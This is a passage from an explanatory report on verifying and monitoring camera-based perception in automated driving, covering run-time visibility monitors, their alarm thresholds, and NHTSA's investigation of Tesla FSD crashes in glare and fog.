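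The collisions are harder to interpret. A simulated crash might depend on light flickering 20 times a second in a way that never happens on a real road. Even with perfect vision, the car could not brake in time from some starts. At its maximum deceleration of 7.9 m/s², it needs about 14 m to stop from 15 m/s, so if it starts at that speed 10 m from the obstacle, it must collide. A single collision also marks the whole cell as unsafe, although other starts in it may be safe.

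The proofs apply to a real car only to the extent that the generated images match those from its camera. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the new generator scored 0.82 against unseen images, compared with 0.49 for an older colour generator with about 130 times as many weights. Both sets of images came from a driving simulator. The researchers acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that their generator matches a real camera.

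The generator's design probably also limits the kinds of light it can reproduce. The lighting numbers multiply and shift whole colour channels and whole layers of image features, which works better for making a scene brighter or yellower than for adding a patch of glare that hides only the obstacle.

The researchers also replaced the original distance network with a simpler one. In about 10 GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and only 10 with a network of the original design and size. But the simpler network's average distance error was 0.38 m, compared with 0.17 m for the larger one. A manufacturer would face the same choice between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

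### Monitors that run while the car is driving

A proof that image recognition works under stated lighting conditions is useful on the road only if the car can detect when the lighting no longer meets those conditions. A run-time monitor is software that checks for this and, when it happens, makes the car slow down, ignore the camera's reading or warn the driver.

**Image quality.** The simplest monitors measure properties of the image, such as the share of clipped pixels, average brightness, contrast or edge sharpness. These measurements take little computation and are easy to explain, but they can miss local problems when taken over the whole frame. A stop sign of 60 × 60 pixels fills 0.18% of a two-megapixel frame, so glare can erase the sign while hardly changing the total number of clipped pixels. Measuring only the sign's area works better, but if the detector has missed the sign, its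 expected position must come from another source, such as a map.

The camera's settings are another clue. If the shutter time and gain are at their minimum and much of the road ahead is still clipped, exposure control has reached its limit. The car can also calculate from the date, time, location and heading whether the sun should be in front of the camera. This works even when the image is useless, but it can't account for clouds, trees or dirt on the windscreen.

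Other monitors detect unfamiliar inputs by comparing each image with the training data. For example, a monitor can measure how far the outputs of one of the network's inner layers are from their average over the training images, relative to their usual variation. It raises an alarm when this distance exceeds a threshold. If engineers set the threshold so that 99% of ordinary validation images fall below it, about 1% of similar images on the road will cause false alarms.

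A monitor that flags unfamiliar images can raise false alarms and miss errors. The recogniser may read a sign correctly in unusual evening light, and misread one in an image that the monitor classes as ordinary. A simpler monitor uses the recogniser's own confidence, but in Pettersen and Zhu's tests, brightening the images barely changed that confidence.

**Disagreement between sources.** If the map contains a stop sign 50 m ahead and the camera finds none, a lorry may be hiding the sign, a road crew may have removed it, or the sun may have blinded the camera, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which. In the earlier example, the camera misses 1% of signs and the map lacks 2%. If these errors are independent, the two sources disagree at about 3% of signs, and the camera is at fault in only a third of these cases. If the map lacks half of the signs that the camera misses, the monitor raises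 no alarm for those signs, because neither source reports them.

All three kinds of monitor have a threshold, and changing it to reduce missed alarms increases false ones, and vice versa. Suppose the camera can't see properly for 100 of the 100,000 seconds in about 28 hours of driving. The figures below for two thresholds are invented, but the pattern is typical for rare conditions.

| Threshold | Bad seconds detected | Bad seconds missed | False alarms, in seconds | Share of alarms that are correct |
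|---|---|---|---|---|
| sensitive: detects 95%, 1% false alarms | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| strict: detects 70%, 0.1% false alarms | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |

The sensitive monitor looks better in a laboratory test with equal numbers of good and bad images. On the road, it would give a false alarm about every 100 seconds if each lasted one second, and drivers would soon ignore it. The strict monitor is easier for drivers to tolerate but misses six times as many dangerous seconds. Requiring an alarm to persist for a second would remove many brief false alarms but would delay warnings.

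A warning can come too late to prevent a collision. At 90 km/h, a driver who takes 2 seconds to react travels 50 m before braking, then needs another 45 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s². The warning must therefore come at least 95 m, or 3.8 seconds, before a stationary obstacle. A test that only checks whether the monitor raised an alarm before the collision would count a warning half a second ahead as a success.

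Li and colleagues suggest that a perception contract could also serve as a monitor. But the contract compares an estimate with the true position, which is not available while the vehicle is moving. The monitor would instead have to find all the true positions that could have produced each estimate.

### The US investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

The most detailed public record of such a monitor in ordinary use comes from a US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system. FSD steers and brakes under the driver's supervision and relies only on cameras to view the road. The case is relevant because the software had to detect when its camera images were no longer good enough, although the crashes did not involve sign reading and some of the conditions, such as fog and dust, were not lighting changes.

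Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced a "degradation detection system" to detect poor visibility and alert the driver. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. The company reported the crash to the regulator on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day.

The investigation opened on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including the fatal one. By 18 March 2026, when the regulator closed this first stage, the number had risen to nine. According to the closing notice, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD in the crashes under review did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately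 before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings where FSD did not detect the impaired view or alerted the driver late. In each of those further crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla's own analysis indicated that the update "may have affected 3 of the 9 incidents" if the cars had had it at the time. This is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented three crashes, and it implies that the other six incidents would have happened anyway. The result also doesn't show that the update detects one in three dangerous situations, because investigators selected only cases where something had gone wrong.

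On the same day in March 2026, the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that often comes before a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. In its notice, NHTSA expresses concern about the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated", and adds six recent incidents that may be related. It also warns that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led the company to report too few crashes in some periods.

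Nine crashes among more than three million cars don't give a failure rate. The count leaves out every occasion on which the system warned a driver in time, as well as the distance driven in glare and fog. The regulator has asked for some of the missing figures. On 2 July 2026, it sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several concern the measures that matter for any monitor:

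- **Range:** the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.
- **Timing:** how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver.
- **Errors:** the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases for two versions of the detection software, with the thresholds used.
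- **False braking:** what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking and slowing, and whether the changes caused the system to miss more real cases.
- **Alerts:** why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

The letter also asks for the monthly distance driven in each mode, which the regulator could use to calculate a crash rate. The regulator still couldn't calculate a crash rate for glare unless Tesla can separate out the distance driven in poor visibility.

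In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the loss of performance in glare. NHTSA asks Tesla to provide test results and identify the cars and software versions that have this capability. Using sensor data from before image processing could avoid losses in that processing, but it wouldn't prevent clipping on the sensor itself or remove fog or dust between the camera and the road.

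The regulator is also examining Tesla's decision to rely on cameras alone, and has requested all material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the decision. He argued that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier, and that people also drive with their eyes. A poor second sensor can make an average estimate worse. But radar that is less accurate in clear weather could still detect a vehicle ahead when glare blinds all the cameras, and the software doesn't have to give it the same weight in both situations. It is not known whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

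Tesla's broader position is that the driver remains responsible. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026), a report on a separate investigation into traffic violations, says the company argues that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. That argument is weaker if the driver doesn't know that the cameras are failing. A driver who sees glare can't tell how much of the road the software no longer detects. NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired the system, and asks Tesla to explain public statements such as Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

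The answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on individual crashes and false braking. The deadline for the figures on range in glare and on missed and false alarms did not change. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing, and Tesla's answers do not appear to be public.
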